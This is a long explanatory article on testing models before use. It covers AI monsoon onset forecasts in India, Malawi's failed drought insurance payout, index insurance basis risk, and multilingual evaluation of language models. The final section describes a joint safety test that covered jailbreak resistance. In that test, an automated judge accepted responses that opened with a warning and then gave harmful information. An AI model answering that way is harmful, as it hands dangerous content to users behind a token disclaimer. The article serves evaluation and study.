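Indian gauge records go back to 1901, while most of the models' training data begin in 1979. The team therefore added the monsoons of 1965–1978, giving most of the AI models a total of 20 test years. AI models run quickly enough for this, and the version tested is the one that will make the real forecasts, whereas developers of physical models often use a different configuration for past years.

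The older years have a weakness as a test: weather satellites supplied little or no data then, so the models started from a less accurate picture of the atmosphere. A poor forecast for 1970 may reflect the starting data more than the model. They also made the models look better relative to the baseline, partly because the average date used as that baseline was about a day less accurate over the longer test period. The team couldn't test every model on the older years. Its forecasts from IFS, ECMWF's physical model and the only conventional model tested, began in 2004. FuXi-S2S's developers hadn't released the model itself, so only three unseen years were available for it.

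Even so, the evaluators were better placed than most mapmakers. They had long local records for the place where people would use the forecasts, so they could test the forecasts there instead of holding out data from another region as a stand-in.

### What the models got right and wrong

In the core monsoon zone, most models' date errors were about two days smaller than the baseline's for forecasts 1–15 days ahead. These models also missed fewer onsets and had about as many false alarms. For forecasts 16–30 days ahead, most models matched the average date or did worse. IFS and GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the baseline up to about three weeks ahead.

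GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, was the only model with larger date errors and more false alarms than the baseline in every test period, apparently at the longer range. In some years, FuXi and FuXi-S2S never forecast an onset, although their other scores were competitive. An evaluator who looked only at average date error could easily have chosen one of them.

Four of the models, including NeuralGCM and IFS, produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period. The share of these forecasts in which the monsoon begins within a given five-day window can be used as the probability of onset in that window. These probabilities were generally too high, as was the crop model's confidence on images from the wrong months.

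Masiwal and colleagues also scored forecasts of the large-scale winds that change direction and strength as the monsoon arrives. Most models beat the baseline by three to four days at lead times of 1–15 days and were still ahead at 16–30 days. But large-scale winds are easier to predict than rain, and the wind forecasts were scored against ERA5, which most of the models had trained on. A test of winds alone would have suggested that most of the models could help farmers a month ahead, but the rainfall test didn't support that.

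The differences between models are less certain than the gap between the two ranges. Ten neighbouring squares share much of their weather, so six years of data provide far fewer than 60 independent cases. Masiwal and colleagues found no model that was best everywhere on every measure and declined to rank the models. The University of Chicago, which led the evaluation, was less cautious in its announcement, reporting that NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models" over nearly 60 seasons. Many of those seasons were in the models' training data.

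### Why the team chose two models

The team selected NeuralGCM and AIFS, partly for their scores and partly because they were practical to run. It dropped GraphCast for its lack of skill several weeks ahead and FuXi for missing whole seasons. It couldn't run FuXi-S2S on current weather data. GenCast had been as good as or better than the others over the 20-year test, but it needed roughly 100 times as much computing, so the team couldn't test it on as many years. The paper doesn't explain why the team left IFS, which isn't an AI model but also did well, out of the final forecast.

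The team also left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and areas where onset dates vary widely within a square. This resembles restricting a map to its area of applicability, except that the team drew the boundary using decades of local rainfall records.

The benchmark therefore met all the conditions for catching a failure before it caused harm. It was done before the messages went out, it showed that some models missed whole seasons, and the team kept those models out of the forecast. Breeders' multi-site trials also catch failures in new varieties early, but this test was much cheaper because it used past rainfall.

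### A baseline that changes as the season passes

A farmer knows more than the average onset date. Suppose the rains usually start on 15 June but haven't started by 26 June. The average date implies that onset has already happened, but the farmer can see that it hasn't. Beating such a baseline therefore doesn't show that a forecast would help the farmer. The first benchmark has this weakness, because its baseline misses every late onset once the average date has passed.

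Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, replace it with an "evolving-expectations" model. The model starts with the distribution of past onset dates and removes the dates that have gone by:

P(onset next week | none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(onset after today)

In one square in the south of the forecast area, the historical chance of an onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. If the rains haven't come by then, the chance rises to 42%. So onset comes after 26 June in about 21% of years (0.09/0.42).

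Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send out a forecast that can't beat this baseline, because farmers who trust it may replace a good expectation with a worse one. NeuralGCM's unadjusted probabilities didn't beat it. Even after the team corrected the overconfidence, the AI forecasts didn't beat it beyond one week. A ministry that had relied on the first benchmark alone might have sent out the AI forecasts by themselves.

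### Combining the forecasts with historical rainfall

The team's solution was to blend both AI models with the evolving-expectations model. For each square, now about 200 km wide, the blend gives the probability that onset will come in each of the next four weeks or later:

P(week j) = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ)), summed over the four weeks

Each score sⱼ is a weighted sum of the evolving-expectations probabilities, the wettest five days and driest ten days in each AI model's forecast for each week, and products of some of these terms. The products let a wet spell count for more at a time of year when an onset is likely. Past years determine the weights, so the blend can rely on the AI models for next week and mostly on history for the fourth week. The blend also restores the dry-spell condition that the first benchmark dropped.

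There are about 150 weights, a lot to estimate from the 25 monsoons between 2000 and 2024. Aitken and colleagues guarded against overfitting by withholding one year at a time. They evaluated the blend mainly with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If a forecast gives 70% to the right week and 30% to the next, its score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

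One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than that of the evolving-expectations model and 25% better than that of the fixed historical distribution. The advantage shrank as the forecasts looked further ahead, but it lasted for four weeks. For 1965–1978, it was smaller and lasted for three weeks. Neither period is a fully independent test, because the AI models had trained on most of the years from 2000 onward and the team had already used the older years to help choose the models. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge both problems and expect the bias to be small.

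### The 2025 season

The 2025 monsoon was a cleaner test, because the team published its forecasts as it produced them. The season was also unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland in Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and stalled five days later for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who heard about the early arrival might have expected early rain at home.

NeuralGCM and AIFS forecasts that started on 20 May predicted the heavy rain in the south and then nearly three dry weeks across much of central India. The table shows how the two models performed in the core monsoon zone over the whole onset season, before any blending.

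| Measure | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date error, 1–15 days | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarms, 1–15 days | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Misses, 1–15 days | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Date error, 16–30 days | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarms, 16–30 days | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Misses, 16–30 days | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, both models did much better than using the average date as the forecast. At the longer range, AIFS did worse than the average date on all three measures and NeuralGCM did better on two of them, so the successful forecast of 20 May was better than the models usually manage a few weeks ahead.

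The blend improved on the fixed historical distribution by about 20% in 2025. It also beat the evolving-expectations model, though Aitken and colleagues don't quantify that improvement in their main text. The scores exclude messages sent after the monsoon's onset, as the researchers define it for farming. Of the 28 squares that were sent forecasts, seven had their onset before the first message, and five more were sent one message one to three days after onset. The ministry kept sending messages until IMD declared the monsoon's arrival by its own, meteorological criteria. Excluding late messages is reasonable when scoring the model, but some farmers still received forecasts after the onset had occurred.

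### What one season can't show

One season is a single sequence of weather that all the squares shared. It can't show whether events forecast at 60% probability happen 60% of the time, because checking that takes many forecasts over many years.

A single season can't settle whether the messages helped farmers, even with a randomised trial. Suppose a message gives an 80% chance of a dry spell and farmers wait to sow, but the dry spell never comes. They may harvest less than neighbours who didn't wait, although waiting was the sensible choice. A trial in 2025, when the dry spell did come, could overstate the benefit of the messages. Aitken and colleagues prove a general version of this and recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. That measure can't replace tests of accuracy, because farmers may also change their decisions in response to a bad forecast, and the proof assumes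 that the forecast's probabilities are accurate and include what farmers already know.

The University of Chicago had some earlier evidence that farmers respond to forecasts, from a study in which about 250 Indian villages received local forecasts. In its announcement, the university promised surveys for 2025 on how many farmers had read the messages and changed their plans. It also quoted Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops. The economist Michael Kremer estimates in the same announcement that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but this is a projection that nobody had measured in the 2025 season.

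### The late monsoon of 2026

India expanded the forecasts the next year. On 12 May, IMD launched a system that forecasts the monsoon's probable progress up to four weeks ahead, with an update every Wednesday. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026). Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the agriculture ministry's digital platforms would pass the forecasts on to farmers.

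The minister who launched the system gave its error as around four days. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the forecasts were made or how large the error would have been from simply predicting the average onset date. The 2025 results may not apply to the new system, because it adds conventional physical models, which the 2025 blend didn't include, and forecasts for much smaller areas. Aitken and colleagues had left finer spatial detail for future work, since onset dates can vary within a grid square.

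The season would have been a hard test. By mid-June the monsoon had stalled for a week, and rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below in central India (Sangomla 2026, *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*). National rainfall for June was 99.5 mm instead of the usual 165.3 mm, the lowest June total since 2014 (Sharma 2026, *June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall*). The monsoon sped up only from 29 June and had reached Delhi by 2 July (Sangomla, *Monsoon advances but July rainfall to be below normal*).

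IMD's separate forecast for Kerala predicted that the monsoon would arrive on 26 May, but it came nine days later, on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, take this as a sign that errors for a single field could be even larger. That may be true, but the Kerala error doesn't measure how accurate the block forecasts were, and none of these reports gives such a measure. The reports therefore don't show whether the Wednesday forecasts warned farmers in central India about the dry June. Aitken and colleagues planned to publish their own blend's 2026 forecasts, as they had in 2025, which would let anyone with the gauge records check that model.

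The Chicago researchers are also working on similar programmes with other countries, and the first partners are Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. The Indian benchmark covers none of these countries. Few places have gauge records as long as India's, but the blend lost little accuracy when the team gave its historical component fewer years of data. That test still used Indian monsoons, so each new country would need at least some years of its own rainfall records to check the forecasts against before sending them to farmers.

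## A failed drought payout and other systems already in use

In 2015, the government of Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The payout depended on an index calculated from satellite rainfall data, without field inspections. The rains failed that season, but ARC's model estimated that almost nobody needed help. Malawi discovered the fault in the model when no money came during a national emergency, whereas India's monsoon team had tested its forecasts on local records before farmers received them.

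Africa RiskView is a crop model that uses no machine learning, and people choose its settings by hand. It failed because one of those settings was wrong for Malawi. A trained model can fail in the same way, because its developers also fit it to past data and farmers may have changed what they grow since then.

### How rainfall became a payout

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, and Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis*, a World Bank study, describe the settings for Malawi. The calculation went roughly like this:

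1. Satellite data give the rainfall in each ten-day period. The model assumes that the soil absorbs 95% of it and can carry up to 50 mm of surplus into the next period.
2. The model assumes that farmers sow maize once 20 mm of rain has fallen in ten days. It then compares the available water with what maize needs at each stage of growth.
3. The result for the season is the water requirement satisfaction index, which is 100 × water received / water needed.
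4. The model compares each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons. Where the index is lower, it uses data on household vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
5. Each affected person adds $42 to the estimated cost of the response. Malawi would receive about 27% of any cost above $58.58 million, up to a limit of $30 million.

In symbols, with n as the number of people affected,

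payout = 0.27 × ($42 × n − $58.58 million)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $30 million. Payments therefore began at about 1.39 million people and reached the limit at about 4 million.

The index depends heavily on how long the maize takes to grow. In this invented example, two kinds of maize sown in December get the same rain. The example uses months instead of ten-day periods and ignores runoff. All figures are in millimetres.

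| | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80 | 40 | 110 | 100 | 330 |
| 120-day maize: water needed | 40 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| 120-day maize: water received | 40 | 80 | 110 | 80 | 310 |
| 90-day maize: water needed | 60 | 130 | 80 | – | 270 |
| 90-day maize: water received | 60 | 60 | 80 | – | 200 |

The slower maize uses little water in December, so 40 mm stays in the soil for the dry January, and its index is 97. The faster maize needs most of its water in January but has only 60 mm available, so its index is 74. The March rain comes too late to help it.

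### Ninety-day maize

Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the national committee that assesses food needs, working with UN agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. Africa RiskView estimated that 20,594 people were affected, about 1.5% of the number needed for a payout. It also placed them all in two central districts, although the committee's field studies had found the worst damage in the south.

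ARC investigated and found that the satellite rainfall agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges and that the model had worked as expected with its settings (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The agency and Malawian researchers then surveyed households and found that the model was set for maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, while many farmers had switched to varieties that mature in 90. Reeves puts the share of short-cycle maize at 60%. With the crop corrected, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million, and ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 14 November.

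The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned for an insurance payout in May 2016 and food distribution by August. The government had estimated that the whole response would cost $395 million, so the payment covered about 2% of it.

In machine learning terms, this was a concept shift, so finding the problem required asking farmers what they had planted. No test of the rainfall data would have revealed it.

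Reeves reports that an interim ARC analysis traced the mistake partly to the team's focus on matching historical droughts instead of current farming. Development agencies and the government had promoted the faster hybrids for years, so anyone who looked for the change could have seen it.

### Sound engine or defective model

ARC concluded that its "technical engine is a robust modelling platform" that had received the wrong input. The chair of its insurance company called for more care in checking the data that countries supply. Reeves blames the model, the data and the process for deciding on payouts, and lists several other weaknesses:

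- The five-year benchmark included several dry seasons, so the model treated rainfall as unusually low in only two districts.
- The model assumed that farmers sowed after the first 20 mm of rain, even if a dry spell followed immediately.
- It left out the effect of that season's high temperatures on how much water the crop lost.
- It didn't give extra weight to water shortages at the stages when maize is most sensitive to them.
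- It ignored rising food prices, which affect people who buy maize as well as people who grow it.

The best evidence for Reeves's view comes from ARC. An earlier ARC analysis had found that changing the maize type raised the number of people affected, but not by enough to trigger a payout. In the same closed presentation, ARC staff described a "perfect storm" of inaccuracies that all pushed the result in one direction. ARC later attributed the failure to the maize setting alone. It may have changed its explanation because researchers at LUANAR university had better data on what farmers grew, but Reeves found no public analysis showing how each setting affected the result.

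The gap between 20,594 and 6.5 million exaggerates the model's error. The government's committee counted everyone who would be short of food, including people still recovering from floods and drought the year before. The model was designed to count only those affected by the current season's lack of rain, so even a perfect model would have given a lower figure. Reeves reasonably objects that such a policy is least useful when people are already weak from earlier disasters. ActionAid also opposes this kind of insurance and would prefer to spend the money on social protection, so its report is partly advocacy.

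ARC's distinction between engine and input matters to engineers, who need to know what to repair, but much less to a government that bought the whole system. If the figure of 2 million is correct, the original estimate was too low by a factor of almost 100, whichever part was at fault.

The two sides also disagreed about what should happen when an index is wrong. Index insurance relies on fixed rules so that the insurer can pay quickly and nobody can influence the result. Some of that advantage disappears if buyers can reopen a decision. The German government, one of ARC's main backers, publicly opposed setting such a precedent. ARC had no agreed procedure for reviewing a payout. Malawi's finance minister told a newspaper in September that the parties had agreed on $4 million, which suggested bargaining, but ARC denied that it had negotiated anything beyond the change of crop. Its spokesperson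 told Climate Home News that the money had still filled a significant gap by helping to pay for cash transfers and restock the grain reserve (*G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*).

### Would a cheap check have found it?

At the request of ARC's management, Bavandi spent five days between November 2016 and January 2017 testing how much the model's output depended on its settings. Bavandi changed one setting at a time, ran the model on the seasons from 1984 to 2016, and recorded the effect on the estimated cost of each drought. For Malawi, the changes covered rainfall data, soil, sowing rules, crop length and the benchmark period. Bavandi and ARC staff labelled each of these changes "likely" or "unlikely" to occur in practice.

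Across all years, shortening the maize season from 12–14 ten-day periods to nine, which Bavandi rated "likely", had the largest effect of any change. In years with large losses, season length also ranked first among Malawi's three most important settings, ahead of the sowing rule and the amount of water the soil can hold. These three settings accounted for at least two-thirds of the likely variation.

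When Bavandi combined several changes, the estimated cost in a large-loss year stayed within $50 million of the original figure only about two times in three. Malawi's payout began at $58.58 million, so plausible disagreements about settings could easily decide whether the country received anything. (Some of the combinations were unlikely ones, which probably widens the range.)

A check like this before the sale would have identified crop length as the first thing to verify. It wouldn't have shown that the setting was wrong, because it only compares the model's estimates with each other, and Bavandi didn't assess accuracy. It also wouldn't have shown the direction of the error. Most changes lowered the estimated losses on average, and one combination that included 90-day maize cut the estimate for 2010 by $60 million, but another raised a year's estimate by $240 million.

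Bavandi and ARC also chose the settings after the failure, when they already knew about the 90-day maize. A team working in 2015 might have tried only 11 or 12 periods. Still, five days of computing and a modest survey of farmers would have cost very little compared with the $4.7 million premium, and the survey team could have used the computed results to decide what to ask.

### What ARC changed

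Malawi stopped buying the insurance for some years. ARC then gave Malawian experts more training, refined the model's settings and divided the country into agro-ecological zones, according to *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the British government.

Malawian officials had wanted separate regional cover from the start because an earlier scheme, which used one national drought index, never paid out despite several droughts. Rain in one part of the country always offset the lack of it elsewhere. A development partner told the evaluators that the new zones had significantly improved the model. The evaluators call Malawi a good example of learning, but their evidence comes from interviews, and they didn't compare the new model's estimates with measured losses.

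ARC also adopted Basis Risk Principles in 2019. Basis risk is the risk that an insurance index doesn't match the policyholder's actual loss. ARC had told Reeves that it didn't expect basis risk to be a problem at the national level. Under the principles, ARC pays when an independent assessment confirms that the model missed a drought, and it aims to do so within four weeks.

The principles were tested in the second half of 2021, when a satellite rainfall dataset from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lost quality and Africa RiskView missed a severe drought in West Africa. The failure affected policies in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger. A comparison with rain gauges or other satellite datasets did reveal the error, which this time didn't come from the crop settings. ARC paid only after the US agency confirmed the fault and ARC negotiated with its reinsurers.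 Mauritania's government received its money in July 2022, about eight months after the first notice of a payout.

Correcting an index afterwards therefore makes it much slower. Ward and colleagues examined 16 drought payouts and found a median of 116 days from the end of the season to payment. Excluding the countries where the model had missed a drought, the median was 68 days, still more than twice ARC's target of 30.

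Confidence in the model has recovered unevenly. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Hillier, Ward and colleagues, 2022), an earlier part of the same evaluation, found that member countries' trust in the model was falling despite ARC's efforts to improve it. In Mauritania, every official and partner the later team interviewed thought the model performed poorly. Both reports recommended that ARC commission a fundamental outside review of the drought model, and the second added that the review should consider other models for countries where this one doesn't work.

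### Malawi's later payouts

Malawi returned to ARC, and the model has triggered payouts there in two more droughts.

| Drought | Payout to the government | When the money arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $8.1 million | January 2017 |
| 2022 | $14.2 million | June 2022 |
| 2024 | $11.2 million | August 2024 |

In 2022, the money arrived before other donors' funds, but no households received help until November, and some areas waited until December. Of the five payouts that Ward and colleagues traced to the recipients, only one led to faster help than usual. Even when the index is correct, a payout can't prevent hunger if the food arrives after families have sold their animals.

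The 2023/24 drought came with another El Niño, and aid agencies described it as one of the region's worst in decades, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). ARC and the African Development Bank presented the $11.2 million insurance payout to Malawi on 2 August. It would support more than 350,000 households, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. That is about $32 per household. The drought affected over 2 million farming households, according to Jimenez-Sanchez's *ARC $11.6m insurance payout to help Malawi farmers affected by El Niño-driven* (2024). The $11.6 million in that headline includes a separate payment to the UN refugee agency, which ICMIF's *African Risk Capacity makes insurance payout to the Government of Malawi* (2024) describes as Malawi's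 partner in the scheme.

This was clearly better than in 2016. The policy paid in the year of the drought, and none of these reports mentions a dispute or a change of settings. But they don't give the model's estimate of how many people were affected, so we can't tell from them how accurate it was. A payout of the right order of magnitude could still come from an estimate that was half the true number.

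ARC has also developed a second kind of cover, which pays when forecasts predict a drought instead of after the harvest fails. Artemis' *ARC pays $11.6m as drought triggers Malawi’s parametric insurance* calls the policy that paid in 2024 "anticipatory", probably confusing it with this new kind. Poole, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, report that the forecast-based product offers up to $6 million and triggered no payout in its first year. Capacity4dev's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance* covers the product's use in the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons. If 2023/24 was the first year, the forecast-based cover paid nothing in a severe drought for which the ordinary policy paid out. Neither document says this directly, so it needs to be checked.

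### Basis risk in Kenya and tests before sale

Basis risk is usually worse for a single household than for a country, because an index describes an area and losses differ within it. *Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016) measured basis risk for herding households in northern Kenya, whose insurance used satellite measurements of greenness to predict livestock deaths in each area. The study compared these predictions with the losses households reported over several years.

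The insurance removed about 63% of the risk from large losses that neighbours shared, such as livestock deaths in a drought, but left policyholders with about 69% of their total risk from large losses. Both figures can be right if only about half of the total risk was shared, since removing 63% of that half leaves about 69% of the whole. Much of the remaining risk came from losses that affected one herd but not others nearby, and a better satellite index couldn't have predicted those.

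Insurance can also leave a buyer worse off than having none. In an invented example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and 40 in a drought, which happens one year in five. A policy costs 10 a year and is supposed to pay 40 in a drought.

| | Normal year | Drought, policy pays | Drought, policy doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 100 | – | 40 |
| With insurance | 90 | 70 | 30 |

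A farmer who pays the premium but whose loss the index misses has 30 instead of 40, in the year when he needs money most. Malawi likewise had paid its premium and went most of 2016 without a payout.

Michael Carter, an economist at the University of California, Davis, and colleagues have proposed a minimum standard based on this comparison. A policy should leave buyers at least as well off as they would be without it, when bad years are given extra weight. A simple way to do this is to use the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/income. Without insurance, the farmer's harmonic mean is 76.9. A policy that catches every drought raises it to 85.1, and one that misses half of them lowers it to 73.3. With this weighting, the policy meets the standard only if it misses fewer than about a third of droughts.

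The insurer can run such a test before selling any policies, but it needs records of what local people lost in past years. Comparing the index only with other satellite data doesn't show whether it tracks those losses.

Before ARC sold its first policies, the economists Clarke and Hill estimated the scheme's costs and benefits at ARC's request. According to Reeves, they found that if payouts came more often than once in six years, governments would do better to receive the premium money directly, assuming each dollar of payout would cost $1.50. Malawi's policy was designed to pay about once in five years, which was too often by this standard, regardless of the maize problem. ARC cites the same study in its favour because it also found large benefits from early aid.

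Sales continue to grow even though such information isn't public. The insurer Britam paid 97.3 million Kenyan shillings in climate-related claims in 2025, largely through policies with satellite or weather triggers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The payments went to more than 402,681 farmers and pastoralists across East Africa, an average of about 240 shillings each, or roughly two US dollars. Readers can't tell from the total how many people lost a crop or a herd and received nothing.

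### Yearly checks on Europe's farm payments

The European Union pays farmers according to the land they use and what they do with it. Under Regulation 2021/2116, every member state must run an area monitoring system, which uses Sentinel satellite images to follow the parcels farmers declare through the season. It might check whether a farmer has mown a meadow by the required date.

The same regulation requires each country to assess the quality of its system every year using a method set at EU level. The authority takes a sample of parcels, establishes what happened on them from sources such as field visits, photographs with coordinates or higher-resolution images, and compares this with the system's decisions. It sends the results to the European Commission by 15 February of the following year. If the assessment reveals deficiencies, the country must correct them. If it doesn't, the Commission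 can request an action plan.

The assessment has to measure wrong flags and missed violations separately. Suppose 1,000 farmers have one meadow each, and 950 of them have mown. A system that wrongly flags 2% of the mown meadows and misses 40% of the unmown ones makes 39 mistakes, so it is 96% accurate. But 19 of the 49 farmers it flags have done nothing wrong, and 20 of the 50 who didn't mow still receive the money. Farmers have a reason to contest a wrong flag, but nobody is likely to report an undeserved payment, so the assessment has to include a sample of approved parcels to find those.

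The yearly schedule is the most useful part of this arrangement. A test in the system's first year could not detect a later change in farming, such as Malawi's switch to faster-maturing maize, but a new sample each season probably would. The results come too late to prevent every mistake in the season they describe, so the system also depends on telling farmers about apparent problems while they can still send a photograph or correct their claim. Because the countries assess their own systems, the Commission's review has to guard against a sample that is too easy.

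### Finding the poorest people in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe the solution in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). For the rural part of the programme, the government and its partners first used a poverty map made from satellite images and other data to choose the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). A second model then used mobile-phone records to find the poorest subscribers in those cantons.

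A poverty map can be accurate on average and wrong about a particular district, just as the cropland maps missed most fields in some countries. The team therefore needed reference data from Togo. It ran a phone survey in September 2020, before the rural payments began that November, and used the answers to train the phone model and measure its errors.

The main measure was the exclusion error, the share of intended poor recipients whom a method leaves out. The phone model reduced this error by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods that the government had considered, which would have paid everyone in the selected areas or occupations. It increased the error by 9% to 35% compared with methods that would need a full register of households. No such register existed, so the first comparison was more relevant to the decision in 2020, but the second is a good reason to build one before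 the next emergency.

Both comparisons cover only people with mobile phones. Someone without a SIM card could not register for the payments or answer the survey, so the measured errors leave out a group that is probably among the poorest.

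## What evaluations of general-purpose AI leave out

The Togo survey left out people without phones, and the researchers could identify that gap because they knew whom the programme was meant to reach. Gaps are harder to identify in tests of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, because a test can miss any of their many uses. People use the same model for homework, medical questions and computer code, in dozens of languages, and companies now run several copies of one model as a team.

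### Tests written mostly in English

Most tests of whether language models behave safely are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that about half of the English-only ones didn't name the language they had studied.

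Most safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that go beyond English include 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body. Counting languages makes the gap look larger than counting speakers would, because a few languages have most of the speakers. But even a language that is included may be represented by little material. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what such datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French. Claims about a whole collection were often untrue for an individual language, and there was no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for Hausa or Swahili.

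Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. A question about American law translated into Swahili tests the model's Swahili but not its knowledge of Kenya. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark results with the judgements of local people and found agreement of 0.68 for locally made benchmarks and 0.47 for translated ones.

### Separating the language from the country

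Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, built a test that separates knowledge of a language from knowledge of a place. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from local school exams, professional certificates and licence tests. The questions fall into four types:

- The answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- The answer depends on the country, as with voting ages and speed limits.
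- The question is about one region, but English-language reference works cover the answer well.
- The question is about one region, and the answer appears mainly in local sources, as with folk practices and regional cooking.

Every model was less accurate on the last type than on the third. The table gives some of the scores for questions in their original language. The first five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the number after each name is its size in billions of parameters. The other three are commercial.

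| Model | Well-documented local facts | Facts mainly in local sources | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 65.4% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 50.5% | 36.1% | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 68.5% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |

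The smallest gap belongs to the weakest model, because it was close to guessing on both types. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores

score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

By this formula, the smaller Llama could answer 18% of the questions about well-documented facts without guessing, and 6% of the others. For Gemini, the figures were 82% and 67%, a gap of 15 points compared with 11 in its raw scores. Guessing on a four-option test shrinks every such gap by a quarter, and a model that guessed every answer would be expected to score the same on both sets of questions.

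Romanou and colleagues also asked the models every question in English. The smaller Llama scored 47.0% over all question types in English and 34.7% in the original languages, so an English test would have overrated it for most of its foreign users. Gemini did worse in English (71.2% compared with 79.7%), so the same test would have underrated it. Part of Gemini's drop may come from the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced. Gemini also lost 5.6 points on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, which shouldn't become harder in English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into types, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

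### Safety tests in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union ran a joint safety test, described in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). It worked as follows:

1. The institutes took 699 prompts from public test sets. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.
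2. They translated the prompts into as many as nine languages besides English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. They ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts.
4. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators then judged the responses too, and their verdict counted where the two differed.

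On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Both models usually did slightly worse outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. English wasn't always the safest language; on privacy, one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best language.

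The judge model's ratings differed from the annotators' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, this happened when a response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge model rated it acceptable. If all the disagreements in Japanese were in the same direction, the judge model's score would be off by 19 points, more than the difference between English and the other languages. A developer who relied on the judge model alone couldn't have told whether Japanese users were less well protected. Researchers face a similar problem when they use the American crop layer to score other crop maps, because the layer is itself partly a model's output.

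The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few annotators per language. The exercise was mainly a trial of methods, and both models were already public, so it couldn't have stopped a bad release. The institutes also didn't disclose which model produced which results. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but a Kenyan company choosing between them can't find out which was safer.

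### Whether stronger models close the language gap

A developer could argue that these problems are temporary, because newer models learn from more languages and carry over more of what they learn in English. Results from the best commercial models support this. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematical reasoning in English and 96.4 in languages with little digital text. Its score fell from 86.5 to 86.1 on scientific reasoning, and fell further, from 87.9 to 81.7, on answering questions about a passage.

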